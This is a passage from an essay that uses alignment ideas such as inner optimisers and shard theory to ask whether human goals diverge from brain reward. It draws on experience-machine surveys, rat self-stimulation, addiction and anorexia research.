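Pruning does occur, and the third step follows from the first two. But a circuit can last longer because of its effects without having survival as an objective. A path across a field to a pub will outlast a path that leads nowhere, because people keep walking on it, but neither path pursues anything. The value-free dopamine signal in the tail of the mouse striatum could preserve a habit in much the same way, since repeating the action strengthens the habit. To count as an inner optimiser, a circuit would have to find a new way of staying in use after the old one failed, and Pope gives no example of a circuit that does this.

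Critics asked Pope how agent-like the circuits were supposed to be, since they might reason about means and ends or just be rules of thumb that happened to work. He replied that his picture was a simplification, and that the brain assembles a new configuration for each situation rather than choosing from a fixed set of circuits. On this view, an inner "agent" would be closer to a family of similar configurations that the brain tends to produce. A simple configuration could also draw on the brain's more sophisticated planning. This account is more realistic, but it makes the claim harder to test because it is no longer clear what is supposed to be trying to survive.

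Some of the facts also have simpler explanations. Pope thinks people hesitate to remove even bad parts of the present world from the future because they have circuits devoted to those parts. One commenter replied that people may value variety because a variety of tools and foods proved useful early in life. Curiosity would have a similar effect, since a brain that finds new information rewarding will prefer a varied world to a monotonous one. Another objection was that Pope hadn't named a human value that conflicts with the brain's basic rewards, once those rewards include learning and prediction as well as pleasure.

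The strong version also makes a prediction that seems to be wrong. If circuits act to keep themselves in use, people should be reluctant to give up any activity that has occupied a large part of their brains for years, even a dull one. A man who has driven the same congested road to work for twenty years has well-practised circuits for every junction, but he is usually delighted to stop. Pope could answer that the commuter's other values override these circuits, and he does say that small groups of circuits can lose. But without an independent measure of their relative strength, that answer could explain any outcome. The more modest idea that earlier values influence which later ones a person adopts is quite plausible, and it doesn't require circuits with goals of their own.

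### Reward as a cause rather than a target

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who helped develop shard theory, argues that reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that came before it, and is not what a reward-trained agent is trying to get. A baby who reaches for a lollipop and enjoys it becomes more likely to reach for lollipops again, even if he has no idea that he has a reward circuit. He might one day learn about the circuit and decide to pursue its activation, but the reinforcement of his reaching doesn't guarantee that he will. If Turner is right, learning from reward normally produces a difference between what people want and what rewards them.

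One objection is that this depends on how closely the agent's goal matches its reward. Suppose an agent learns to want to finish tasks, and that doing so nearly always earns the highest reward. An agent that cares about the reward itself will do slightly better in the few cases where the two differ, so further training should favour caring about reward. Byrnes has answered that a sufficiently intelligent agent that cares about finishing tasks may never meet those cases, because it could foresee that they would change its goals and avoid them. The critics found this plausible when the exceptions are rare and extreme, as with addictive drugs, but much less plausible when small differences are common.

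Byrnes thinks, more than Turner does, that learning brings desires back towards reward. In his view, lifelong reward learning fits a person's desires ever more closely to the innate rewards. It can also remove desires, as when depression makes an old hobby unpleasant. Turner claims that an agent that learns from reward won't try to maximise it, but Byrnes would say only that it won't necessarily do so.

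Another objection is that human brains do much more than search for behaviour that brings reward, and the other processes may have a large effect on what people want. One critic thought that a theory in which every desire comes from innate reward didn't fit well with people's fear of death or their wish for their children to succeed. If that is right, we can learn little about what reward learning does from the observation that people don't pursue reward. Byrnes replied that programs we call reward learners also contain plenty of other machinery, such as the part that learns to predict the world. He accepts that other things influence human goals, but thinks reward has an outsized influence.

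Culture is probably the most important of the other influences. A commenter on Byrnes's essay about the aliens pointed out that, for most of history, people lived alongside slaves and saw them suffer every day without objecting to slavery, so innate compassion was plainly not enough to turn them against it. The commenter suggested that people extend their moral views through argument and learning from others, and that the conclusions acquire emotional force only after long exposure. For example, a student who reads about factory farming might come to believe she shouldn't eat meat, still enjoy bacon months later, and only by the following year find that the smell puts her off.

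Some everyday motives do fit Turner's description. Theriault, Young and Barrett (2021) distinguish the wish for a good reputation from a "sense of should", a felt obligation to do what other people expect. A person with this sense wants to follow the rules and isn't aiming at praise, money or any other reward, while someone who cared only about reputation would be satisfied with appearing to follow them.

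A motive can aim at something other than reward and still bring in as much reward as any alternative. A shopkeeper who gives a blind customer the right change out of a sense of obligation isn't thinking about her reputation, but she may have more customers, make more friends and sleep better than a rival who calculates when it is safe to cheat.

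## What refusing and seeking direct reward shows

The honest shopkeeper is hard to classify because honesty may bring her as much reward as cheating would. A more revealing choice would set the things a person cares about against a much larger amount of reward. Wireheading is such a choice. It means stimulating the reward system directly, for example through an electrode in the brain, instead of obtaining the things that normally activate it. Many people dislike the idea, and some alignment researchers take this as evidence that humans don't pursue reward. The argument runs as follows:

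1. Direct stimulation would give a person more reward than ordinary life.
2. People understand this.
3. Many of them would refuse it.
4. Those people are therefore not pursuing reward.

Most of the evidence about refusal concerns the experience machine, which the philosopher Robert Nozick described in 1974. He meant it as an objection to hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. The machine would convince someone floating in a tank that she was writing a great novel or making a friend. An electrode would be less attractive because it would not give her even the illusion of these things, so surveys about the machine probably understate how many people would refuse the electrode.

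### How many people would refuse

*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports that 66 of 79 first-year students preferred reality to Nozick's machine. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 77 per cent of 1,642 philosophers said they would not enter the machine and 13 per cent said they would.

These people may be attached to the life they know rather than to reality. In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the scenario by asking students to imagine that their lives so far had been a simulation and that they could now leave it. He gave each version to 24 students. In one, they were really inmates of a maximum-security prison, and in another they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. Even in the Monaco version, half chose to stay in the simulation. De Brigard attributed this to status quo bias, an irrational preference for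 things as they are. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he defends this explanation again and adds that people already find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

The same bias appears in small everyday choices. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes students who were randomly given a mug or a chocolate bar and could swap it for the other at no cost. Only about 10 per cent did. People generally care about avoiding a loss roughly twice as much as making an equal gain, and anyone who enters the machine gives up their whole existing life.

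Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking participants which life would be best from now on for Boris, a stranger who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and has had nearly all his best experiences in the machine. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, kept Boris but made the two lives equally enjoyable. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, again asked people about themselves. In one version of the survey, all the participant's family and friends had already entered their own machines and were out of reach, but the participant's machine would simulate improved versions of them.

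| Study | The decision | People asked | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Enter Nozick's machine | 79 | 16% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine or wake up in prison | 24 | 87% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine or wake up rich in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers | Choose for Boris, who enjoys the machine far more | About 80 | 55% |
| Rowland | Choose for Boris, who would be equally happy either way | 81 | 10% |
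| Weijers | Enter a machine with much better experiences | 140 | 42% |
| Weijers | Enter it after family and friends have entered theirs | 101 | 68% |

The wording clearly makes a large difference. Status quo bias probably explains part of it, but the evidence for the bias is weaker than some summaries suggest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that only 13 per cent of De Brigard's participants chose reality. That figure comes from the students who were told that in reality they were in prison, which is enough to explain why most of them stayed in the machine. The Monaco result is better evidence for the bias, but it comes from 24 people, and leaving the machine would also have meant losing everyone they knew.

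Rowland's result shows that most people prefer reality when happiness is equal. Critics object that he didn't let participants answer that the two lives were equally good, although he replies that only one of the 73 who chose reality said it made no difference. But participants gave up no happiness by choosing reality, so the result doesn't show that people would give up reward for it. Rowland thinks many people value both reality and happiness, and would accept the machine if it were pleasant enough.

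The more relevant people are the 58 per cent in Weijers's later survey who turned down experiences described as vastly more enjoyable. Many seem to have been thinking of their families. The machine would have given them convincing company, so if they refused for the sake of their actual relatives, they cared about those relatives and not only about the rewards of being with them. More people accepted once their relatives were out of reach, but this could be because reality had also become lonelier. The 32 per cent who still refused are harder to explain as reward seekers.

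According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34 per cent of those who turned down the original machine in Weijers's study ignored part of the description, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Excluding them still leaves about 44 refusals to 13 acceptances, so it seems that many people would refuse even when they understand the description. But understanding a description may not be enough to make a brain value what it describes.

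### Whether refusing could be a way of pursuing reward

In one discussion of wireheading, a commenter argued that refusing protects future pleasure. A man lying in bed with a wire in his head can't earn a living, and he may not notice that the house is on fire. He also learns nothing new, and learning may itself be innately rewarding. These are good reasons to avoid a real electrode, but the thought experiment could include a trustworthy caretaker who keeps the man safe and the current on until he dies at ninety. Many people would still refuse. Another commenter added that people don't refuse because they have calculated their future pleasure, just as most people who object to killing one patient to save ten with his organs haven't worked out the long-term effects on society.

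The philosopher Matthew Silverstein similarly objects that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire to stay in reality. If so, the refusal is itself a product of pleasure seeking. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this objection relies on unconscious motives for which there is no evidence. It accepts a weaker version, in which people refuse partly to escape the distress of thinking about entering the machine. Some people skip dental appointments for the same reason, even though they know the treatment would spare them more pain later.

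Seth Herd, who studied dopamine and decision-making as a neuroscientist and now writes about AI alignment, has an explanation for how this could happen. He thinks people do try to maximise reward but do it badly. They can't add up all the reward a plan would bring, so they imagine a few of its most striking results and roughly average how rewarding each one seems. For a father considering the machine, the most striking result might be his daughter crying at the breakfast table. That image could outweigh forty years of pleasure that he can't picture. On Herd's account, the father decides based on the plan's current learned value rather than the reward he would get if he went ahead.

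Weijers similarly describes intuition as a fast comparison between an imagined situation and past experience. Nobody has experienced anything like the machine, so the brain has to compare it with poor substitutes.

The prediction-error formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose an ordinary day has a learned value of 10 for the father. His brain values a day in the machine by comparing it with a long film and a stay in hospital, and arrives at 2. The true reward would be 100. He refuses, because 10 is more than 2, and since he never enters the machine, no error ever corrects the estimate. Now suppose someone connects him for a day without asking. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no further reward afterwards, the error and the new value are:

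δ = 100 − 2 = 98

new V = 2 + 0.1 × 98 = 11.8

The next morning, he values the machine more than an ordinary day and asks to go back. Both times, he has chosen the option with the higher learned value.

If Herd is right, the argument's last step fails, because someone can refuse a large reward while pursuing reward as he estimates it. His choice still diverges from reward by the definition used here, since he knows about a more rewarding option and turns it down. But the cause would be a bad estimate, not a goal that has become independent of reward.

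Participants in Weijers's 2018 survey read that they had already tried the machine and found it far more enjoyable than real life. If learned value comes from experience, reading this can't have the same effect as spending an afternoon in the machine. All these surveys therefore measure what people want before they have used the machine.

Herd also expects people to pursue reward more strictly the better they are at reasoning. A commenter replied that many very rational people do the opposite when reward conflicts with what they value most. The philosophers' survey slightly supports the commenter, although philosophers who choose reality imagine the scenario incorrectly about as often as other people do. The commenter also pointed out that even a committed hedonist has to give up present pleasures for the sake of his older self. Someone who can do that can evidently work for something other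 than his present pleasure, and it is an open question whether he will use that ability to maximise pleasure.

### What happens once the current is on

James Olds discovered by chance at McGill University that a rat would seek direct brain stimulation. According to a National Academy of Sciences memoir of his life (2024), he was giving a rat brief electric pulses through an electrode in its brain while it explored an open space, and it kept returning to where it had received the last pulse. In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, Olds and Milner (1954) then let rats stimulate their own brains by pressing a lever. The rats received nothing else for pressing, yet they kept doing it at a rate that NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* describes as comparable to the rate for natural rewards.

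In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds (1958) reviewed the experiments that came next. Without any stimulation, rats stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, mostly by accident, and no more than about five times an hour after that. When the electrode was in one of the most effective places, a single pulse made the rat immediately start sniffing in the corners and handling whatever was in its way until it hit the pedal again. Within a minute or two it was pressing once or twice a second. Rates reached 7,000 presses an hour. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then carried on at the same speed.

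To test whether the rats sought the stimulation or had merely fallen into a compulsive movement in a small box, Olds put the pedal at the end of a maze. The rats' average time on the first run of each day, before any stimulation that day, fell from over 100 seconds to 50, then 30, then 12. They were running towards something they had learned to expect. In another experiment, rats had to cross a grid that gave them increasingly painful shocks to the feet. Well-fed rats endured far more pain for the stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food did for a meal.

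These results support the claim that direct stimulation can outweigh ordinary rewards, at least in its power over behaviour. They don't show that the rats enjoyed the stimulation, because "wanting" can occur without "liking". The effect also depends heavily on where the electrode is. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the front of the brain, could press the pedal 1,000 times when given only an hour, but one of them pressed only 1,000 times in 24 hours when the pedal was always available, apparently because it had had enough. Of 76 electrodes that Olds placed more or less at random, 36 made rats seek the current, 11 made them avoid it, and the rest had no effect on motivation.

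Discussions of the rat experiments often mention two human cases. In 1972, Charles Moan and Robert Heath at Tulane University described a young psychiatric patient they called B-19. They had put electrodes in his brain as part of an attempt to change his homosexuality, an aim that would rule out the experiment today. When they let him stimulate his own septal area, he pressed the button as many as 1,500 times in a three-hour session, reported pleasure and sexual arousal, and protested when the researchers took the device away.

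In 1986, Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her thalamus to treat chronic pain. Stimulation also produced erotic sensations. At her worst, she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family. She developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, and tampered with the device to make it stronger. Several times, she begged her family to limit her access to it, then soon demanded it back.

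The two cases show that people can stimulate themselves compulsively, but not how often they would. Doctors publish such cases because they are unusual. B-19 was a troubled man with a history of drug use, and the researchers caring for him wanted a particular result. The woman was in pain, so relief may have contributed to her behaviour. Neither case shows what would happen to a healthy person who tried an electrode out of curiosity.

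### Addiction

Drugs provide evidence from far more people. Cocaine slows the removal of released dopamine, nicotine excites dopamine neurons, and opioids quieten the cells that normally restrain those neurons. All three raise dopamine whether or not anything good has happened.

This could interfere with learning in a specific way. Juice stops producing a prediction error once the monkey fully expects it, so the value of the light levels off. In 2004, the neuroscientist David Redish proposed that expectation can't cancel the effect of a drug. If D is the extra dopamine the drug produces, his model gives the error as

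δ = max(r + γV(s′) − V(s) + D, D)

The error is never smaller than D, however much the person expects from the drug. Suppose D is 1, the learning rate is 0.1 and the drug brings no other reward. The learned value of taking the drug rises by 0.1 with each use, reaching 1 after ten uses and 5 after fifty, whereas the value of the light in the juice example never reached 1.

The model is probably too simple. It implies that cocaine should prevent blocking, because there would always be a prediction error left to learn from. In 2007, Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this in rats and found that blocking occurred as usual, so expectation evidently cancels at least part of the drug's effect. But a large error over the first few dozen uses could still be enough to give a drug an exaggerated value.

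Most people who try these drugs don't become dependent, with nicotine as the main exception. In 2011, Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues estimated from a large 2001–2002 survey of American adults that about 68 per cent of nicotine users become dependent at some point in their lives. The figures were 23 per cent for alcohol, 21 per cent for cocaine and 9 per cent for cannabis. Estimates vary with the population and the diagnosis. A 2020 review by Janni Leung and colleagues found that about 13 per cent of people who use cannabis are dependent on it and 22 per cent have some form of cannabis use disorder, a wider category.

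Dependence usually ends, too, so a drug's strong influence on a person's goals is seldom permanent. In a companion study, Lopez-Quintero and colleagues estimated that half of the people who become dependent on cocaine are no longer dependent after about five years. For alcohol this takes about 14 years, and for nicotine about 26.

Addiction can look like a goal diverging from reward. Suppose a roofer loses his job, his friends and eventually his teeth to a drug, and knows he would be far better off in a year if he stopped. He is giving up primary reward by any reasonable count. He is also resourceful enough to find a new dealer within a day when his old one goes to prison. His drug seeking can therefore meet this report's definition of an inner optimiser, although some of it is probably habit.

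However, the cause is almost the opposite of the hermit's. The hermit keeps polishing phrases after the rewards for it have stopped, whereas the roofer's drug keeps triggering a strong dopamine signal, and his behaviour follows that signal at the expense of things he cared about before. The signal has diverged from the outcomes it normally tracks, such as food and company. Addiction is therefore better evidence that a corrupted reward signal can take over a person's goals than that goals can diverge from the signal.

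### Refusal before exposure and compulsion after it

Many people aren't eager to try the machine or the electrode even when they understand what it does, which suggests that they aren't simply trying to activate their reward circuits as much as possible. But their goals don't seem fully independent of reward either, because a strong dose of it can change them. A person who tries heroin for a month, for example, often can't return to her garden without regret. Together, these reactions suggest that reward shapes goals mainly through experience. People pursue the things they have learned to value through past rewards, so a reward they have never had has not yet shaped their goals.

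This fits both Turner's claim that reward causes people to want things without being the thing they want, and Herd's view that people seek reward using poor estimates. In the father's case, both would predict a refusal on Monday and a request to go back on Wednesday. The surveys don't distinguish between the two views, and neither do the rat experiments, because the rats had no preference about the electrodes before the first pulse.

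Like the disarmament campaigner who turned down the meditation workshop, a woman who turns down heroin at a party may do so because she believes she would love it. Some religious groups avoid other temptations for the same reason. Pope explains this as the circuits that hold her values protecting themselves, but self-protecting circuits aren't needed to explain her refusal if she already cares about her children and can predict what the drug would do to them. Herd could reply that she is only picturing an addict she once knew, which lowers the drug's learned value.

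An offer without lasting effects would help separate these explanations. Suppose the woman could have one hour of the drug's pleasure, with a guarantee that her desires and memory would then return to exactly how they were before. If she had refused the drug only to protect her goals, she would have no reason to refuse this offer. If she still refused, either she would find the thought of it unpleasant in itself or she would object to pleasure that came from nothing she valued.

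Portenoy's patient shows that such goals can survive exposure to the reward even when they can't control behaviour for long. She had felt the reward thousands of times, so she wasn't underestimating it when she asked her family to take the device away.

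## What severe divergence would look like in a person

Portenoy's patient neglected her health and her family to keep using an electrode, but she survived. Whether her case counts as a catastrophe depends on how you measure catastrophe, and the people in the 2020 discussion had different measures in mind.

Scholl took severe divergence to mean the death of the organism. He also mentioned a second kind of disaster that people seem to avoid, in which someone ends up with goals unrecognisably different from what their brain originally rewarded. Demski preferred to ask whether a person gets persistently low dopamine reward, and perhaps also whether they manipulate the dopamine system in a clearly misaligned way. Another participant suggested counting having few children as a sign of divergence, but that measures failure by evolution's standards rather than the brain's reward signals.

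These measures can classify the same person differently.

| | Dies of it | Reward stays low | Manipulates the reward system | Goal is unrecognisable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climber who loves her sport and dies in an avalanche at 30 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Man who spends three miserable years on Swahili grammar | No | Yes | No | No |
| Roofer who loses his job and friends to a drug but lives | No | Yes, apart from the drug | Yes | No |
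| Retired clerk who happily memorises timetables for railways that closed before he was born | No | No | No | Probably |

The climber may have followed her rewards closely all her life and died through bad luck. If we measure severe divergence by deaths, we therefore include some people whose goals never diverged and miss anyone who wastes sixty years on a goal but dies of natural causes.

Dopamine mostly tracks surprises, so a prisoner who gets the cold cell and thin soup he expected has a prediction error of about zero. Demski's measure therefore works better if it refers to primary reward. Even then, illness, poverty or grief can keep a person's reward low without any goal causing it. Low reward is a sign of divergence only if it results from what the person pursues and they know of an option that would bring more reward.

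Whether a goal is recognisable depends on how much the observer knows. The clerk's timetables seem less strange if his father was a signalman who rarely talked about anything but trains. The hermit's love of phrases is easy to trace to praise, yet he goes without food and warmth to pursue it. The writer Kaj Sotala argued in the discussion that a learned goal would usually remain recognisable as a special case of the original goal. If so, this measure would miss most proxies, including very harmful ones.

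### Why a divergent planner could look normal

Demski also argued that an inner optimiser with divergent goals would still pursue health, allies and resources, because they help with almost any goal. Alignment researchers call these convergent instrumental goals. Suppose a woman cares about nothing except building a full-size copy of a medieval cathedral. She eats well and looks after her heart because the work will take forty years. She starts a construction firm to raise money, and remembers people's birthdays because she needs volunteers. To her neighbours, she looks like an ordinary businesswoman who is fit and popular.

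One participant made a similar comparison with governments. Russia's revolution, civil war and purges changed its behaviour abroad less than one might expect. Other countries still faced a state that wanted to extend its influence and resist invasion.

If this is right, the small number of ruined lives shows that few people pursue their goals self-destructively, but it is only weak evidence that most people's goals match their rewards. The argument doesn't establish that hidden divergence is common, because a woman whose goals followed her rewards perfectly would also look after her heart and remember birthdays. The cathedral builder also gets a lot of ordinary reward from meals and her volunteers' company, so she may be giving up less reward than her single-mindedness suggests.

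Her goal would show only when it conflicted with things that usually serve it, such as her health. At seventy, with the roof unfinished, she might have to choose between paying for the last of the timber and paying for an operation. Some goals conflict with health much sooner. Someone who wants to be as thin as possible can't look after her body for long without compromising that goal.

### Anorexia nervosa and its death rate

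Scholl's leading candidate for a catastrophic failure was anorexia nervosa, an illness in which people severely restrict what they eat, intensely fear gaining weight and have a distorted view of their bodies. It seemed natural to him to think of the illness as an optimiser for thinness that sometimes becomes powerful enough to override almost every other goal, though he wasn't confident about this.

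*Personalized models of eating disorder symptoms and suicide risk* (2025) repeats an earlier estimate that the illness affects about 4 per cent of women and 0.3 per cent of men, probably meaning at some point in their lives.

Anorexia is also unusually dangerous. *Systematic Review and Meta‐Analysis of Mortality in Patients With Anorexia Nervosa* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2025) combined 22 studies and found that patients died at about five times the rate of other people of the same age and sex (ratio 5.06, 95 per cent confidence interval 3.47 to 7.38). The true ratio for everyone with the illness may be lower, because most of the studies came from specialist clinics, which tend to see the sickest patients, and the review excluded studies in which nobody died. *Mortality and hospital admissions in people with eating disorders* (2025), which used the records of English general practices, found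 a hazard ratio of 3.49. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but both show a large increase. Lai and colleagues also cite an older estimate of 5.1 deaths per 1,000 patients per year, or about one patient in twenty over ten years, though later researchers criticised its methods.

Douglas Knight, another participant, doubted that these deaths fit Scholl's description. As he understood it, very few people with anorexia actually starve to death. Many kill themselves, often abruptly, and he thought that wanting to be thin explains those suicides no better than it explains suicides among people with schizophrenia. Scholl replied that he meant deaths from the damage caused by eating too little, not suicides. Knight thought this claim would be reasonable but weak. He added that many people misjudge risks without anyone calling them insane.

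The figures partly support both of them. Lai and colleagues attribute 21 per cent of the deaths to suicide and 19 per cent to heart problems. If patients die at five times the normal rate, about a fifth of the deaths would have happened without the illness. Subtracting those and the suicides leaves at most about three in five deaths that starvation might explain, which is still too many to dismiss. Knight is right that suicide doesn't make a patient thinner in a sense she could care about, although years of pursuing thinness may have made her life unbearable.

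Even so, a woman whose heart fails after ten years of hunger may have wanted both to be thin and to stay alive. Her death would then result from her pursuit of thinness, but it would not show that she valued thinness more than her life.

Anorexia may fit Demski's measure better. In *Different Brain Regions Support Deliberation during Food Choice*, Muratore, Hartnett and colleagues (2026) studied 30 hospital patients who had been ill for seven years on average. The patients' average score on a depression questionnaire was 31.5 out of 63, compared with 1.4 for healthy women. A questionnaire doesn't measure primary reward, and starvation itself can make people miserable, but these patients seem unlikely to be getting as much reward as they could.

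### A goal, a habit or an altered response to food

At least three things could explain why someone with anorexia refuses food. She may be pursuing thinness, she may have a habit of refusing, or she may no longer find food rewarding. She would be a clear case of a misaligned inner optimiser only if she were pursuing thinness.

Suppose a patient took a pill that kept her weight the same whatever she ate, and she was certain it worked. If she had been avoiding cake to stay thin, she could now have a slice. If avoiding cake was a habit, she would probably keep pushing the plate away for a while, just as a well-trained rat keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. If cake had come to disgust her, the pill would make no difference. No such pill exists, so researchers rely on less direct evidence.

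Much of the evidence comes from a task in which people choose what to eat. Foerde, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in brain and behavior during food-based decision-making*, asked women to rate 76 foods for healthiness and tastiness. Each woman then chose between a food she had rated as neutral and each of the other foods, knowing she would get one of her choices as a snack. According to *Recent developments in treatments for eating disorders* (2025), people with anorexia choose high-fat foods less often than healthy volunteers do, and choices in the task correlate with how much people actually eat.

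*Neural Mechanisms Supporting Maladaptive Food Choices in Anorexia Nervosa* (2015), an earlier brain-imaging study by Foerde, Steinglass and colleagues, found that patients used the dorsal striatum, the upper part of the striatum, more than healthy people did when choosing food. *What can food-image tasks teach us about anorexia nervosa?* (2018) adds that the connection between this region and part of the prefrontal cortex was related to how much patients ate. Many researchers associate the dorsal striatum with habits. In Columbia News' *Eating Disorder Study Shows How the Brain Dictates Food Choices*, Steinglass suggests that the patient's brain first learns that eating less is somehow rewarding and then turns it into a routine. For example, compliments from friends might reward a diet at first, and the patient might keep dieting long after those friends have become alarmed.

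The habit account has less support from experiments that test for habits directly, which Foerde (2025) reviews in *Exploring Habits in Anorexia Nervosa*. Patients describe their restriction as habitual, more so the longer they have been ill. But in one experiment, people learned which responses prevented an unpleasant noise, and the experimenters then disconnected the headphone for one ear. Patients were not significantly more likely than healthy people to keep responding to cues that had become harmless. Three experiments with another devaluation task also found no significant difference, while a fourth found a shift towards habit in patients who restrict food without bingeing or purging.

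The two-step task gave a different result. Patients planned less than healthy people, whether playing for money or food, even after regaining weight. Their habitual learning was no stronger than normal, so the balance had shifted towards habit only because they planned less.

The patients' age may matter. *Avoidance habit learning in adolescents and young women with anorexia nervosa* (2025) compared 45 underweight patients with 45 healthy people of the same age and found no difference in avoidance habits. The patients did better at the task overall and made more use of brain regions involved in control. The researchers suggest that excessive pursuit of goals may be more important than habit in young patients.

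That supports Scholl's picture of an optimiser for thinness, and so does the ingenuity clinicians have long described. A patient who can't skip meals in hospital may hide food in her sleeve, exercise in the shower or drink litres of water before a nurse weighs her. She is finding new means when the old ones fail, which a habit can't do. Weak planning in the two-step task doesn't rule out such an optimiser, because a person might plan badly for coins and very well for thinness. But many patients seek treatment, so thinness evidently hasn't taken over all their planning. If there is an optimiser for thinness, it often competes with the person's other goals.

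The remaining possibility is that food has lost its reward. Scholl considered a version of this, in which the prefrontal cortex somehow alters the reward system so that food repels even someone who is dying and doesn't want to be repelled. Refusing food would then follow the person's current rewards, and the fault would lie in the reward signal, as it does in addiction.

The evidence for this is inconsistent. *Altered value-based decision-making in anorexia nervosa* (Brown, Nuñez and Wierenga, 2024) cites studies that found less activity in reward regions when patients expected or received a reward. But *Goal-directed vs. habitual instrumental behavior during reward processing in anorexia nervosa* (2019) found no such difference between 37 patients and 37 healthy people. Foerde reports that the few direct measurements of dopamine have shown increases, decreases or no change.

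If starvation temporarily distorted the response to food, choices should improve as patients regain weight. In the 2021 study, 24 patients had reached a normal weight about two months after their first scan, but they chose high-fat foods no more often than before. Patients whose activity in part of the dorsal striatum fell the most did tend to choose more high-fat foods. The lack of overall change counts against a distortion that ends as soon as weight returns, but not against one that lasts longer or began before the illness.

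Some of the most useful evidence comes from a study by Muratore and colleagues, in which participants rated how much they would like to eat each of 60 foods, then made 210 choices between pairs of them. The patients avoided fat, but they followed their own ratings as consistently as the healthy women did, and a model of decision-making fitted both groups equally well. The patients also used the striatum more when thinking about food, but the researchers don't know whether this greater use is a cause or a result of the illness. The study also had fewer participants than planned.

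These results make it less likely that patients choose lettuce while wanting ice cream. They don't show whether the cause is a goal or an altered response to food, since a woman might give ice cream a low rating out of either disgust or fear of getting fat. If she is terrified of gaining weight, each refused meal also brings relief, which is itself a reward.

The explanation may also change over the course of the illness. A teenager in her first months of dieting plans carefully, but she gets compliments and a sense of achievement, so she may not be giving up much reward overall. Ten years later, she is clearly giving up a lot, but habit may explain more of her behaviour. So it is hard to find planning and clear divergence in the same person at the same time. A patient who still invents new ways to avoid food after ten years is the best candidate for showing both, but none of these experiments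 tested for that ingenuity.

### Compulsions, fetishes and hunger strikes

Scholl also mentioned obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which people have recurring unwanted thoughts and feel driven to repeat certain actions. A man with the disorder might wash his hands forty times a day until they bleed, although he knows they were clean after the first wash. By Demski's measure, this could be severe, since he may lose his job and most of his evenings because of it. But his goal is easy to recognise, because everyone has reasons to avoid dirt and disease.

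Habit explains part of the disorder. In 2014, Claire Gillan and colleagues trained people to press a pedal to avoid electric shocks. After long training, people with the disorder were more likely than others to keep pressing after the experimenters disconnected the electrode. Relief probably also contributes. Each wash briefly reduces the man's anxiety, and because he always washes, he never finds out that nothing terrible happens if he doesn't. If so, his brain is overestimating a danger, which is different from having acquired a goal that no longer depends on reward.

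Sotala's example was sexual fetishes. He had argued that feedback would gradually correct a learned goal that drifted away from reward, but then noticed that fetishes usually appear early in life and seldom go away. A man who has found rubber boots arousing since his teens may still do so at sixty. As with contraception, this is a mismatch by evolution's standards, but his brain may have nothing to correct, because the boots still bring him sexual pleasure. His goal would diverge from reward only if he kept pursuing boots after they stopped arousing him, or gave up a much happier life for them.

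Scholl acknowledged that people sometimes choose to die for their beliefs. In 1981, ten Irish republican prisoners starved themselves to death in a prison near Belfast in a dispute over their status. Their demands included the right to wear their own clothes and to refuse prison work. Bobby Sands, the first to die, lasted 66 days and was elected to the British Parliament during his hunger strike.

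Hunger strikers use starvation as a method, whereas for someone with anorexia it is a side effect of wanting to be thin. A hunger striker can stop as soon as he gets what he wants, and he can accept water and salt to last longer. He plans the strike and has weeks to change his mind. If he dies, he loses all the reward that the rest of his life would have brought.

It is harder to say that his goal has diverged from reward. If he expects to wake up in paradise, he may be pursuing the largest reward he can imagine on the basis of a false belief. An atheist doesn't expect paradise, but he has his comrades' admiration and dreads letting them down. Herd's account could explain his choice, because he can imagine the shame of surrender more vividly than the pleasures of another forty years. But if his family describes those years to him at his bedside, and he understands them, expects the shame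 to fade and carries on anyway, his is a clearer case of a goal outweighing reward than most deaths from anorexia.

### How often it happens

Severe divergence is rare by Scholl's measure. Of 1,000 women, about 40 might have anorexia at some point. At the older estimate of 5.1 deaths per 1,000 patients a year, two of the 40 would die within ten years, roughly one of them from something other than suicide or ordinary causes. Even one in 1,000 is probably too high, because many of the 40 would have a milder illness than the patients in mortality studies, although some would be ill for more than ten years. Fatal hunger strikes are much rarer.

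Persistently low reward is probably more common. Besides the people with anorexia, about 2.3 per cent of American adults have obsessive-compulsive disorder at some point in their lives, according to a 2010 estimate by Ayelet Ruscio and colleagues. Some people have both disorders, and habit, fear or an altered response to reward may explain many cases better than a divergent goal does. We can therefore use diagnoses to decide where to look for divergence, but not to count the people who have it. Addiction would add many more people if manipulating the reward system counts as divergence.

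There is no comparable estimate for people whose goals have drifted far from what their brains once rewarded. Hospital records would miss people like the clerk with his timetables and the woman building her cathedral. To find them, researchers would have to ask healthy adults what they still get from their goals and what they would give up to pursue them.

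## How self-models might create or restrain separate goals

If a researcher asked the retired clerk why he memorises timetables for closed railways, he might say he is a railwayman at heart, although he spent forty years in an insurance office. His answer draws on his self-model, the brain's representation of the person as an agent with traits, wishes and a will.

A self-model could give people goals about themselves, such as being honest or being a railwayman, and these goals might diverge from reward. It could also help people notice an impulse and resist it, which might bring their behaviour closer to reward. Some people's self-models contain several agents, which raises the question of whether their brains contain several optimisers too.

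### Desires about desires

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people differ from other animals in having desires about their own desires. He compared two drug addicts with the same craving. One hates the craving and wants to act on his desire to stop, but he loses the struggle and takes the drug. The other, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, also takes it but doesn't care which of his desires wins.

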